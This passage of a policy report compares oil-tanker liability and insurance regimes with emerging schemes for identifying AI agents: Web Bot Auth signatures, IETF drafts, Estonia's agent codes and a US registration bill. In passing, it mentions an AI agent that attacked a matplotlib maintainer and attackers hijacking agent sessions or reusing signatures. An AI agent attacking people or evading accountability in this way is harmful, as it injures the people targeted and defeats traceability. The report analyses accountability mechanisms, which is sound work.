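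Most large ships get this insurance from P&I clubs, associations of shipowners who insure one another. Thirteen of these clubs cover about 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to IGP&I, IOPC Funds and ITOPF's *Liability and Compensation for Ship-source Oil Pollution in the Marine Environment* (2021). Since members pay for one another's accidents, a club has a good reason to turn away careless owners.

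### The liability limit and the international fund

In return for strict liability, the owner can normally cap what they pay. The cap depends on the ship's gross tonnage, a measure of its internal volume. The convention states it in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), a unit of the International Monetary Fund worth about $1.49 at the rate IOPC Funds (2025) used. For a ship above 5,000 gross tonnes:

limit = 4,510,000 + 631 × (gross tonnage − 5,000)

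A tanker of 60,000 gross tonnes has a limit of 4,510,000 + 631 × 55,000 = 39,215,000 SDR, or about $58 million. The limit stops rising at 89.77 million SDR, which a ship reaches at about 140,000 gross tonnes. An owner who caused the damage on purpose or recklessly can't rely on the limit, but the insurer still can.

Above the owner's limit, victims can claim from the 1992 Fund, an intergovernmental body with 122 member states. Its money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year. Some states have also joined a Supplementary Fund. The totals below are cumulative.

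| Layer, for a tanker of 60,000 gross tonnes | Who pays | Total available |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's limit | Owner or insurer | $58 million |
| 1992 Fund | Oil receivers in member states | $302 million |
| Supplementary Fund | Oil receivers in states that joined it | $1.1 billion |

A large spill can cost much more than the owner's share. For a tanker that ran aground off Oman in 2026, a maritime risk specialist estimated that the clean-up alone would cost $200 million to $500 million. The owner's $58 million would cover between 12 and 29 per cent of that. The 1992 Fund could pay the rest if the clean-up cost $200 million, but at $500 million victims would be about $200 million short and would each receive only part of their claim. SourceMaterial's *Shadow fleet slicks test limits of EU sanctions* cites an estimate by CREA that one large spill could cost up to €1.4 billion to clean up, more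 than even the Supplementary Fund could pay.

The 1992 Fund also pays when the owner can't and there is no adequate insurance, so it covers some of the ships whose owners ignore the rules. IOPC Funds' *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes guidance for states on investigating spills when the owner or insurer is unknown. But victims must still prove their losses, and payment can be very slow. After the small vessel *Redfferm* spilled oil in Lagos in 2009, 102 communities claimed $26.25 million. The Fund's file lists the insurer as "Not insured or unknown", and the Fund had paid nothing by August 2025.

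### The *Erika* and the companies behind it

In December 1999 the *Erika*, a 24-year-old tanker, broke up off Brittany and polluted about 400 kilometres of coast. The CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, describes the companies involved:

- Tevere Shipping, registered in Malta, owned the ship.
- Selmont International, registered in the Bahamas, managed its business.
- Panship Management handled maintenance, certificates and the crew.
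- RINA, an Italian classification society, certified its condition.

The French oil company Total had in effect chartered it.

Victims who claimed under the conventions did not have to sort out these roles. They received a total of €129.7 million, according to IOPC Funds (2015). The limits were lower then, and the owner's insurer and the Fund could together pay at most 135 million SDR. ITIC (2024), a shipping insurer, puts the total damage at around €500 million, nearly four times what the victims received. Part of the difference is a €200 million clean-up that Total paid for itself (Smith, 2012).

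French prosecutors also brought criminal charges, and victims joined the case to seek damages. IOPC Funds (2019) reports that they won €203.8 million, of which €165.4 million was for material losses, €34.1 million for moral damage and €4.3 million for harm to nature itself. The convention would not have covered the award for harm to nature, because it limits payments for environmental harm to lost profits and the cost of reasonable restoration work.

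The courts could award damages against parties other than the owner only if channelling did not protect them. In September 2012 France's highest criminal court upheld the convictions of Tevere's representative, Panship's president, RINA and Total. According to IOPC Funds' *Decision ID* (2013), the court accepted that channelling could protect all four, even RINA, although the convention does not mention classification societies. But it found that they had been reckless and had therefore lost that protection. An appeal court had earlier excused Total from paying damages.

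Total had already paid €171 million under a 2008 verdict, and RINA paid €35.8 million. These payments show that a court can hold liable the companies that chose, managed and certified a ship. But the case took almost 13 years, and it helped that Total was a large French company with a reputation to protect. A trading firm that existed only on paper in Dubai could have ignored the judgment.

### The *Prestige* and its insurer

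The *Prestige* sank off north-western Spain in November 2002 with a cargo of heavy fuel oil. The London P&I Club was known to be its insurer, and the next year the club deposited the amount of the owner's liability limit with a Spanish court. The formula then in force based the limit on tonnage, so for a ship of about 42,800 gross tonnes it was only about 19 million SDR.

Spain wanted far more. In January 2016 its Supreme Court held the ship's master criminally liable and ruled that the owner could not limit its liability (IOPC Funds, 2023). The court also held the club liable up to its $1 billion policy limit. Under the convention an insurer can limit its liability even when the owner cannot, so Spain had to base the larger claim against the club on Spanish law and the policy itself.

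The club replied that the policy required disputes to go to arbitration in London and obliged it only to reimburse the owner for sums already paid. A company whose only ship has sunk is unlikely to pay first. English judges sided with the club. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against it in 2022, but the High Court in London still refused to enforce the Spanish judgment in 2023. IOPC Funds lists the *Prestige* among the spills it is still working on.

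Compulsory insurance quickly covered a small part of the damage. For the rest, Spain faced a dispute over contracts and jurisdiction, which the convention avoids for claims within its liability limit.

### Arresting the ship

Someone with a claim against a ship may be able to find the ship even if they can't find its owner. In most maritime countries, they can ask a court to arrest it while it is in port. The ship then can't leave until the owner pays or provides security, such as a bank guarantee. If nobody comes forward, the court can sell the ship and divide the money among the claimants. An arrest secures money for a private claim, unlike a detention by port inspectors, which is meant to get the ship repaired.

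Claimants can sometimes arrest another ship that belongs to the same owner. After the *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, Britain had its sister ship, the *Lake Palourde*, arrested when it called at Singapore. Many owners now put each ship in a separate company, which makes such arrests harder because the sister ship formally belongs to a different company.

Under the convention, an owner who is entitled to the cap can free an arrested ship by depositing the full amount of the limit with a court. Courts in all member countries must then release the owner's ships and other property. Arrest therefore puts pressure on the owner to provide the money. It is much less useful when a tanker has sunk or broken up, because the wreck may cost more to remove than it is worth. Neither the *Erika* nor the *Prestige* was worth arresting after its accident.

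### Tankers without a known insurer

Most of the shadow fleet sails without mainstream insurance, partly because sanctions stopped many of the large P&I clubs from covering ships that carry Russian crude, as Comité Maritime International's *Highlights from the November 2024 sessions of the governing bodies* reports. The certificate requirement should stop such ships, but a certificate is only as reliable as the government that issued it. Member countries must accept one another's certificates, and a country that doubts an insurer's finances is entitled only to consult the issuing state. If a ship's papers come from a fake registry, no government has checked its insurance. Port checks also miss tankers that pass a coast without calling at a port. At a meeting in November 2025, the director of the international funds urged member states to verify insurers and certificates, according to Comité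 Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds*.

Since 2022 he had been warning about a spill from an uninsured or unsafe ship, according to IOPC Funds' *The potential impact of sanctions on the international liability and compensation regime* (2026), a note dated 7 April. On 8 June an explosion off Yemen disabled the *Caroline Bezengi*, a tanker carrying about 800,000 barrels of Russian oil. The crew abandoned ship, and on 30 June the tanker ran aground on an Omani island. An analyst quoted in MarineLink's *Oil Spill From Sanctioned Tanker Reaches Oman Coastline* (2026) said the slick covered more than 2,000 square kilometres by mid-August.

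Gehrke (2026), a former wargame designer at the US Naval War College, describes what Oman found when it looked for someone who would pay. His article also appears as FleetLeaks' *Shadow Fleet's Dark Legacy* (2026).

| Where Oman could look | What it found |
|---|---|
| Registered owner | A Marshall Islands company, dissolved in February, with a dead-letter address in Shanghai |
| Flag state | Cameroon, which had suspended its international register in February because of fraudulent websites |
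| Insurer | None publicly identified |
| 1992 Fund | A spokesperson said it was treating the incident as an act of war, which the treaty excludes |

*A sanctioned Russian insurer has quietly emerged behind the salvage* (Sellers, 2026) cites a Lloyd's List report that the Russian insurer AlfaStrakhovanie was funding work on the wreck. The EU and Britain have both sanctioned the firm, so the salvors needed waivers before they could take its money. The funding suggests that the ship may have had some cover, though it doesn't show that the insurer would accept claims from fishermen. If the ship was insured, sanctions made it harder to collect from the one party that might have been able to pay.

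Oman's compensation depends on what caused the explosion. If it was an accident, the owner is liable and the Fund should cover what the owner does not pay, up to its limit. If saboteurs caused it outside any war, the owner is exempt but the Fund should still pay. If it was an act of war, neither has to pay. Security sources and Greenpeace suspected a limpet mine, but nobody had claimed responsibility, and the tanker had sailed close to two wars.

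The Fund has to prove that the exclusion applies, and Oman has three years to sue. The spokesperson's remark was not a final decision, because the Fund's governing bodies had not yet met to discuss the spill when Gehrke wrote in late August. Meanwhile, Oman was paying for the response on its shoreline. On 6 December its emergency committee was still discussing how to unload the wreck, according to Times of Oman's *NCEM holds a meeting to discuss cases of environmental pollution* (2026).

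The case is therefore an imperfect test of what happens without insurance. A well-insured tanker that hit a mine in wartime could also have left Oman with the bill. But Oman would at least have had an insurer to sue, and the insurer would have had to prove that the explosion was an act of war.

### Compensation and the reason to take care

Suppose a tanker is worth $30 million and has no insurance against its own loss. An extra $500,000 a year of maintenance would cut its yearly chance of a major spill from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent. A spill would cost other people $200 million, so the maintenance would save them an average of $800,000 a year, which is more than it costs. Whether the person who controls the ship pays for it depends on how much of the loss they would bear.

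| What the controller stands to lose | Average yearly saving from maintenance |
|---|---|
| The ship only | $120,000 |
| The ship, plus premiums that fully reflect the risk up to the $58 million limit | $352,000 |
| The ship and the whole cost of the spill | $920,000 |

The maintenance pays for itself only in the last case. If the insurer is fake, the controller risks losing only the ship. A careful insurer makes the controller more cautious, but not cautious enough, because the liability limit leaves most of the loss to others. The 1992 Fund doesn't add to the controller's costs, since oil receivers finance it whether or not they hired the ship.

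Real P&I clubs can also insist on repairs or refuse to insure a ship, and port inspectors can detain it, so the gap may be smaller in practice. The gap would be hard to measure because port inspections and tanker design improved over the same decades. The French judgments in the *Erika* case also reduced it, by making those who managed, certified and hired a bad ship pay for some of the damage. This took more than a decade of litigation, which channelling was meant to avoid.

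A registry can therefore give victims someone to claim from without revealing who really controls the ship. This requires a solvent insurer behind each entry, and someone has to check that the insurer is real before the ship sails. But a controller hidden behind that insurer may lose little from a disaster, and so has less reason to prevent one.

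## Agent IDs issued by developers and domain owners

An oil tanker's insurance certificate names an owner and an insurer, so people on a polluted coast know where to send their claims. AI agents carry no equivalent, though since 2025 some have signed their requests to websites with a cryptographic key. A valid signature is good evidence of which company's service sent the request, but it usually gives no information about the deployer who instructed the agent.

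### The 2024 proposal

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) set out the first full framework for agent IDs. It proposed attaching each ID to one running instance of an AI system, as a tail number attaches to one particular Boeing 747. It defines an instance as roughly one user's chat session. Two sessions with the same model can behave quite differently because the users gave different instructions or an attacker hijacked one of them.

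Their ID consists of an identifier and some attributes. One part of the identifier stands for the system and the other for the instance. They tentatively suggested that the ID should include, or link to, these attributes:

- A system card, which documents the system and may include test results.
- A database of incidents involving the system.
- The IDs of any instance that created this one and of any that it created.

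The list does not include the user's name. Chan and colleagues thought an ID should include it only where the stakes are high, such as when a company's agent works with critical infrastructure, and that perhaps only the authorities should see it. In other cases, the company that runs the system, such as OpenAI, might keep a private record of which account each ID belongs to, much as a vehicle registry does for number plates. They call this company the "deployer". This report calls it the vendor, and uses "deployer" for what they call the "user".

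In an example from Chan and colleagues, a user's agent starts several subagents, some of them with other vendors, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each subagent's ID with the record of its call. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the subagents back to the original agent and, perhaps with a warrant, get the user's details from the vendors' logs. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could also trace network addresses, so the IDs might only save time.

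Vendors would issue the IDs, since they start the instances, but they and their customers have little reason to use IDs unless someone else requires them. Governments could make banks ask for an ID before an agent moves a large sum, and websites could slow down agents that have none. Chan and colleagues compare this with HTTPS, which encrypts web connections. No central authority enforced HTTPS, but it became normal after browsers began to warn people about sites without it. They recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents handle money or contact people, and think services should still admit agents without IDs.

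They also identified several weaknesses. An attacker who uses someone else's ID could get an innocent user blamed. A user could break the link between two instances by pasting an old conversation into a new session. The attributes could be out of date. By April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card. The framework also did not cover agents that people run on their own machines.

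### How a website checks a signature

Companies have since built a simpler system that identifies a service rather than an instance. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, proposed it in May 2025 as Web Bot Auth. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes the two older methods the system is meant to improve on: the identifying string a program sends, which is easy to copy, and the network address, which cloud companies share among customers and reassign.

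The current version is Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft by engineers at Cloudflare and Google. Suppose a travel company's booking agent visits a hotel's website:

1. The travel company has created a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own domain.
2. The agent signs its request with the private key. It adds the signature, a description of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the address of the public key.
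3. The hotel's website, or a firm such as Cloudflare on its behalf, downloads the public key from that address and keeps a copy for later visits.
4. The website checks the signature. If it is valid, someone who holds the travel company's private key signed the request.
5. The website can now log, slow down or block everything that arrives with signatures from that address.

Meunier and Major stress that a valid signature reveals "nothing about who operates the Agent", whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. They also point out that an agent can abandon one address and set up another. They designed the protocol for honest agents that want websites to recognise them.

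A signature can be weaker evidence of what an agent did than it seems. It may cover only the website's domain and the address of the agent's keys, in which case anyone who observes it can reuse it for a different request to the same website until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute. The signature also does not cover text that the agent posts unless the agent signs a digest, a short code computed from that text. Without a digest, the operator of a signed agent that posted a libel could argue that the signature does not prove what the agent posted.

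Agents could largely solve this problem by signing a digest whenever they post, buy or send something. Meunier and Major made signing the digest optional because most automated requests only fetch a page. That choice makes more sense for managing traffic than for establishing who did what.

If someone steals an agent's private key, the owner can delete the matching public key from its domain but can't tell websites to stop accepting it. Each website keeps accepting the thief's signatures until it refreshes its copy of the public key.

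### Other ways to name an agent

Several other schemes are under discussion, and most also prove control of a key or a domain. The proposed .agent domain ending would reserve part of the domain name system for agents, and DNSid also relies on that system. A .agent name would be no more informative than a .com name unless the registry required electronic ID from every registrant, as Denmark's registry does from residents.

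IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) describes a file in which an agent's operator declares the agent's identity, purpose and expected number of requests. Operators supply these details themselves, much as registrants did under the old WHOIS system.

The Agent Name Service is a directory for finding agents. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) criticises the framework that includes this directory for relying on outside issuers to vouch for what an agent can do. An attacker who took over an issuer could get it to vouch for a different model. The paper proposes tying an agent's ID to its measured behaviour, a fingerprint of its model and a time-limited grant of authority from a person.

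This grant comes closer to identifying a deployer than anything in Web Bot Auth. But it leads only to the online identity the person already uses, which may be a pseudonym. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid identifiers at negligible cost.

| Scheme | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The signer holds a key published at a certain web address | Who operates the agent and who instructed it |
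| Signature Agent Card | Nothing beyond the operator's own statements | Whether those statements are true |
| DNSid or a .agent name | Someone controls a domain | Who that is, unless the registry checks |
| Agent Name Service | An issuer vouched for the agent's abilities | Whether the agent still runs the same model, and who deployed it |
| Anonymous Bot Authentication (discussed below) | The agent belongs to an approved group | Which member of the group it is |

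### The debate at the IETF

The IETF set up a working group on Web Bot Auth in October 2025, and many of its engineers were sceptical. According to IETF (2025), several people at a meeting in Montreal that November asked what problem the group was trying to solve, and one expected the overall effect to be negative. Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone could publish someone else's public key on their own site. The current draft partly addresses this by making the agent sign the address of its keys along with the request. A stranger who copies the travel company's public key therefore cannot make the company's requests appear to come from his own domain.

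The group adopted the draft in September 2026, but the draft does not cover delegation, in which one agent or service acts for another. In an example from Meunier and Major, an agent fetches a page through a remote browser, and both the agent and the browser sign. The website can verify that the browser forwarded a request signed by the agent, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

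Delegation came up repeatedly at IETF 127, the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, had proposed a session on how to hold agents accountable when they act for users across several services. The IETF declined the request in July but held a session on the subject at the November meeting. The discussion was at an early stage, and the agenda ruled out presentations of technical solutions and gave the longest slot, 30 minutes, to what a future group should work on.

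Web Bot Auth took almost 15 months to get from the same stage to an adopted draft. At that pace, an AUDIT group would have its first adopted draft in early 2028. Companies may not wait for that, since they were using Web Bot Auth long before the IETF adopted it.

A record of delegation would help a victim more than a better signature would, because the chain of delegation starts with the deployer. But as Flanagan points out, a service can confirm that an agent has authority without learning who granted it. A finished delegation standard could therefore still leave the deployer anonymous.

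Other bodies are working on parts of the problem. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, mentions six besides the W3C and IETF, and finds less duplication between those two than one might expect. In August, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) still listed agent identity standards as missing in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department.

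### The name behind the key

A signature's usefulness to a victim depends mainly on whose domain holds the key. Amazon signs browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. As with ChatGPT Agent, a victim has to ask the vendor which customer was involved. Rijo reports that Amazon plans to give customers separate keys, which would let a website block one customer without blocking the rest.

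Vendors probably know their customers better than most domain registrars know theirs, because many customers pay monthly and leave payment records. But Web Bot Auth does not require a vendor to answer a victim's questions. Domain registrars had similar freedom after 2018 and refused or ignored most early requests.

An operator can also register a domain for a few dollars, publish a key there and sign its own agent's requests. The signature will be as valid as Google's. To find out who the operator is, a victim has to look up the domain's contact record, which is probably redacted or in the name of a proxy.

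Even if the victim gets the registrant's details, they may well be false. If the domains behind harmful agents were like the phishing domains that Clayton and Mansfield studied, even perfect signatures would lead to a reachable registrant in at most 7.5 per cent of cases. Signing improves binding, because the website can tie a request to a domain, but it doesn't make the domain's record more accurate.

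### Shopping for an issuer

If operators can choose who issues their IDs, some will look for the least demanding issuer, as some shipowners and buyers of shell companies do. Chan and colleagues acknowledged that the scammer in their example could use vendors that issue no IDs.

Websites could rank issuers by how many of their agents misbehave, much as port authorities rank flags. This would put some pressure on Amazon or OpenAI, which can't easily give up their domains and have many honest customers to lose.

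It would work much less well against an operator who issues his own ID. An agent has no equivalent of a ship's IMO number, so it can reappear under a new domain with no record. Websites could treat every new domain with suspicion, but that would also penalise honest newcomers.

Port inspectors also share their findings, but Web Bot Auth gives websites no way to warn each other about an agent. Cloudflare can partly fill this gap because it checks signatures for many websites. It also requires operators to register their keys before it treats their traffic as verified. If most websites came to rely on Cloudflare, a private company would decide which agents can use much of the web.

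### When it pays to refuse unsigned agents

Signing is still voluntary, and the available figures suggest it is uncommon. Only one of the 30 products in the 2025 AI Agent Index signed its requests. In 2026 Google began signing some of its own agent's requests, but it calls this experimental and advises websites to keep using the older checks by default. Cloudflare's *AI Insights* tracks the adoption of agent standards across 200,000 leading domains, but it doesn't measure how many agents sign.

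A website that refuses unsigned agents too early loses business. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a shop each day. 900 are honest and earn the shop $1 each on average, while 100 are abusive and cost it $5 each. Only 90 of the honest agents sign their requests, and none of the abusive ones do. If the shop refused unsigned agents, it would lose $810 of honest business to avoid $500 of abuse. It would come out ahead only if more than 400 of the honest agents signed.

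If each abusive visit cost $20, the shop would gain by refusing unsigned agents immediately. This may help explain why payment companies moved early. Rijo reports that Cloudflare, Visa and Mastercard were already building schemes for agent purchases on top of these signatures in October 2025.

The example overstates the benefit of requiring signatures, because abusive agents can sign too. If all 100 abusive agents bought a domain and signed, the shop would still lose $500 to abuse and would have turned away only honest customers. So a website that requires signatures also has to choose whose signatures to accept.

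Cloudflare could speed up adoption by changing its default settings. It already blocks crawlers that collect AI training data on all new domains unless the owner chooses otherwise, according to its *Content Independence Day, one year on*. Blocking unsigned agents by default would work like an agreement among neighbouring ports, because an agent turned away by one website could not simply go to the next.

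But Cloudflare's interest in identification is partly commercial, because it can't charge a crawler for access without knowing whose it is. It started testing a service that charges crawlers in July 2025, on the same day it added signatures to its programme for verified bots.

### The surveillance objection

Critics of agent IDs worry about the privacy of the people behind the agents, as in Flanagan's example of the secret job interview. Chan and colleagues add that IDs could work like tracking cookies, that companies might use the IDs to rank people and unfairly refuse some, and that governments could force vendors to reveal who uses an agent.

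Critics also worry that websites will use IDs to decide who may read public information. The digital rights group EFF points out that journalists use automated tools to investigate discrimination, the Internet Archive uses them to preserve web pages, and shoppers use them to compare prices. IETF slides from the Montreal meeting predicted that websites would block their opponents. For example, Walmart might block Amazon's agents, and X might block those of the CCDH, a group that campaigns against online hate. In *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF*, an article reprinted by Techdirt, EFF says that it and its allies have already fought off some IETF proposals.

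One reply is that an ID can identify a company rather than a person. IETF's *WG Action*, which announced the founding of the Web Bot Auth group, refers to bots that belong to a company, a developer or a product. Meunier and Major likewise recommend keys that represent a role or a company, because a key tied to one person would make that person easy to track. This protects people who use ChatGPT Agent, because all of their requests carry the same signature. It gives less protection to a researcher who runs her own agent from her own domain, because her key represents one person whatever she calls it.

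IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), another draft, would protect her better. An agent would show an anonymous credential proving that it belongs to an approved group, such as bots whose operators have promised to behave well. X could not tell the CCDH's agent from any other member's. But if a member broke its promise, the victim could not tell from the credential which operator to pursue. The draft discusses this trade-off between anonymity and precise action against abuse.

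How much weight each side gets should depend on what the agent is doing. Reading a public page seldom harms anyone, and if an agent sends too many requests, a website can limit the rate without knowing who sent them. When an agent spends money, publishes something or contacts a stranger, it can do harm that someone has to answer for. These cases are close to the ones Chan and colleagues singled out. If websites asked for IDs only in these cases, most of EFF's examples would be unaffected, but the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer would still have needed an ID.

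Websites may go further, though, and demand identification from readers as well. Meunier and Major write that a missing signature is no evidence against the sender, but they let each website decide how to treat unsigned requests. Publishers have reasons to be strict. Noble (2026), writing for EFF against bills that target anonymous crawlers, accepts that news sites have legitimate concerns about server strain and lost advertising revenue. Flanagan adds that an agent that finds the cheapest offer without showing its user an advertisement threatens some companies' business models. A rule that protects anonymous reading would therefore probably have to come from outside the websites.

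### Agents without a vendor

When someone runs an agent at home on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, there is no vendor to issue the agent an ID. Chan and colleagues left this case for later work but suggested a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that automatically issues HTTPS certificates to websites.

Such a service would keep honest hobbyists from being shut out of websites that require IDs, but it would do little to identify dishonest hobbyists. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a domain, not who the applicant is, so a fake bank can get a certificate for its own domain as easily as a real bank can.

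An operator who wants to stay hidden can also leave the agent's requests unsigned. Websites can refuse unidentified agents only when they can distinguish agents from people.

Chan and colleagues suggested using CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software. A visitor who failed would have to show an agent ID or accept restrictions. They saw this as a stopgap because software was already getting better at passing.

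As such tests fail, websites may ask visitors for stronger proof that they are human, which would also burden people who never use an agent. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* warns that users may increasingly have to choose between privacy and access. It also criticises proposals that would have a visitor's device prove that its software is trustworthy, because a few makers of operating systems and hardware would then decide which software can use the web.

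Websites could avoid much of this by asking agents for identification only where they already ask people for it. If an agent pays with its operator's card, the payment can be traced to a bank that knows the operator's name, whichever model the agent runs on. Posts from a free account can't be traced this way, and a state-issued code would not help if the operator left it out and posed as a person.

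## State registers of agents: Estonia, the United States and China

On 12 November 2026 Estonia's cabinet approved a bill that would let people register a second personal number for software that acts on their behalf. A bill in the US Congress would instead register the companies that provide agents. For China, a paper published in July 2026 proposes dividing up the record of who operates an agent, so that no party can read it alone. All three are still proposals, so the best evidence about them comes from older registries.

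### Estonia's second number

Every resident of Estonia has an eleven-digit personal code, and the tax office, banks, pharmacies and schools all file their records under it. In *Built for Delegation*, Ilves (2026), a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, compares the code to an address rather than a lock and points out that it appears on invoices and class lists. The code is an identifier, and a stranger who knows it can do nothing with it without the person's credentials, which are an ID card or phone and the PINs.

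Estonia's online services also let people act for one another. An accountant can log in to the tax office as herself and file a client's return, using rights the client has granted her. Ilves found more than 190 permissions he could grant for tax and customs reporting alone. Each grant, called a mandate, records who gives the right, who receives it, what it covers and when it ends.

Software can't receive a mandate because it has no identification code. An agent that does a bookkeeper's work therefore has to log in as its user, so the tax office sees only the user, and the agent can do anything the user can. The agent code is meant to fix this. In the design Ilves describes, it has the same format as a personal code but comes from a visibly different series, probably starting with 9, and a separate register links it to the agent's owner.

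Suppose a freelancer wants an agent to prepare her tax return:

1. She registers an agent code, which the register links to her personal code.
2. She gives the agent code a mandate to read her income data and fill in the return until 30 April, but not to submit it.
3. The agent presents the code to the tax office and proves that it may use it.
4. The tax office looks up the mandate, lets the agent fill in the form and refuses to let it submit.
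5. The tax office's log shows the agent code, so anyone who reads it later can tell that software did the work.

The code stands for the freelancer's software in general, not for one program. Ilves credits this reasoning to Taavi Kotka, who observed that a person might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions in a single day. This avoids most of the counting problems that Arbel and colleagues described, because nobody has to decide whether two copies are the same agent. It also makes a ban harder to escape. If a bank blocks the freelancer's agent code, she can't get a new one in seconds, as Moltbook's users could.

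The code would do less to help a victim find the deployer. When an agent files a false claim under its user's login, the tax office can already see whose login it was. The code would limit what the agent can do and provide evidence of whether a person or a program acted. That evidence can matter a good deal in deciding who was at fault, as Shambaugh found at matplotlib.

### How the plan shrank

Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed the idea in June at a meeting of his AI advisory board. The Estonian Government's *Prime Minister Michal* (2026) describes "AI ID codes" for agents that act for people, companies or organisations. A user could limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment or acting within a financial limit. Michal called the code an "AI personal identification code" in a post quoted in ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to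 AI agents* (2026). Ilves said in August that the plan involved no new rights or legal personhood for agents, in reply to a Bloomberg headline announcing legal rights for bots.

The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, is responsible for the bill. She used to run e-Residency, the programme that gives foreigners an Estonian digital ID. *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), an article in the Russian-language Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости, reports that other public bodies had 12 days to approve the draft. Practitioners, state agencies and lawyers criticised the draft, while the other ministries did not comment.

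The first plan let individuals and companies register agents, and allowed several agents per person. By late October the government had narrowed it, as Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports. At first only individuals will be able to register, with one agent each, and the government will assess the results before going further.

*Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the version the cabinet approved on 12 November would amend the Public Information Act. Parliament, the Riigikogu, still has to approve it, so nobody can register an agent code yet.

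Leaving out companies excludes many of the deployers a victim might look for. A company ran the price-watching agent in the small-shop example, and organisations were behind both July incidents. The government may have left companies out because it already knows who its residents are, whereas a company's code would identify the company only as well as the company register does.

The limit of one agent each matters less if it means one code each, because Ilves's design already puts many agents behind a single code. If it means one program each, someone with five agents would have to leave four unregistered.

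### Cybernetica's objections

The strongest criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. In 11 pages of comments, it called the draft incomplete, contradictory, poorly prepared and potentially dangerous if adopted unchanged. It advised ministries not to approve it. No ministry had approved the draft by the deadline, and the State Chancellery was the only government body that did. The ministries' silence is weak evidence that they agreed with Cybernetica, since they had only 12 days to study the bill.

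Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, told the broadcaster ERR that registration alone would not make an agent secure. The agent would also need a way to prove its identity and sign that was about as strong as an ID card or the phone-based Mobile-ID and Smart-ID. He warned that the whole system could become less secure if agents had weaker protection and users gave them broad authority.

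He argues that the bill creates an identifier without ensuring that a good credential goes with it. A strong credential is also harder to give to software than to a person. Someone who signs with an ID card has to enter a PIN each time. An agent that works overnight has to hold its own key, so an attacker who takes over the agent can use the key too.

Vahtras replied that the codes would not give agents identities, but would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. This answers the critics who feared a new kind of legal person, though it is hard to reconcile with the June announcement that agents would get "digital identities". It does not answer Ansper's objection, because a service can use the code to tell a person from a machine only if the machine can't pass itself off as the person and other machines can't use its code.

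Ilves wrote his article two months before Cybernetica's comments, but parts of it bear on the dispute. He describes the agent code as something software can "authenticate as and act through", so he assumes a credential of the kind Ansper wants. He also argues that the plan is modest because Estonia already has a working system of mandates. Narrow mandates would limit the damage from a hijacked agent. In the freelancer's case, a thief could read her income data but couldn't submit a return. But Ansper was worried about users who grant broad authority, and many will probably do so to save themselves trouble.

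Another project addresses some of the missing parts. *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, from the state's information system authority (RIA), describes work on how a public service should check whom an agent represents and what it may do. The project separates permission to read information, to take an action, and to obtain a person's approval or signature, and having one should not imply having another. It has a budget of €1 million and runs until April 2028. If parliament passes the bill soon, people may hold agent codes well before most services have an agreed way to check them, which supports Cybernetica's complaint about preparation. But a small voluntary scheme might be a sensible way to find out what the services need.

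The code is also a poor fit for some of the minister's own examples. Vahtras mentioned agents that search for cheap flights and pay with their user's credit card. A foreign airline doesn't file its records under Estonian personal codes and has no reason to ask for an agent code. The risk to the card would stay the same unless the bank limited what the agent could spend.

Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026) reports that supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt. The mandates are a real improvement on giving an agent one's own login, but the claim that the code will make agents' actions safe is much harder to defend until someone has decided what credential agents will use.

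### The American bill

The AI AGENT Act was drafted in June 2026 and introduced in Congress in July. Under the bill, companies that provide agents register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency. A provider may attest to its own compliance. Evaluation may take up to 180 days. If a private certifier approves a provider, the provider is presumed to comply with the rules, and anyone who disagrees has to prove otherwise. Providers that break the rules can lose their place in the register.

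The entry names the provider rather than the customer who gave the agent its task. The owner of the small shop could at best learn which vendor to ask, and only after working out whose product had sent the requests. That would help somewhat, since Hugging Face didn't know at first which company to contact. But the matplotlib operator would not appear in a register of providers.

Self-attestation has a poor record in Britain, where even errors that anyone could find, such as ownership loops, stayed on the company register. The FTC would have a harder job. A false statement that a provider's agents stay within their permissions may look the same as a true one, so somebody has to test the agents.

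An attestation can still be useful after something goes wrong. California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, and a signed statement to a regulator would give a prosecutor in such a case a definite claim to check against the facts. This works best against large companies with offices and a reputation, because a provider that exists only on paper risks little by signing a false statement.

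Evaluation could replace the provider's claims with evidence, but a full-length evaluation takes 180 days. If a provider changed its agent once a month, the tested version would be about six versions old by the end. The system cards that Chan and colleagues wanted to attach to agent IDs have the same weakness.

Private certifiers could work faster, but if providers choose and pay them, they have the same reason to be lax as the firms that form companies. The presumption of compliance makes a lax certifier even more attractive, because its customers get legal protection as well as a certificate.

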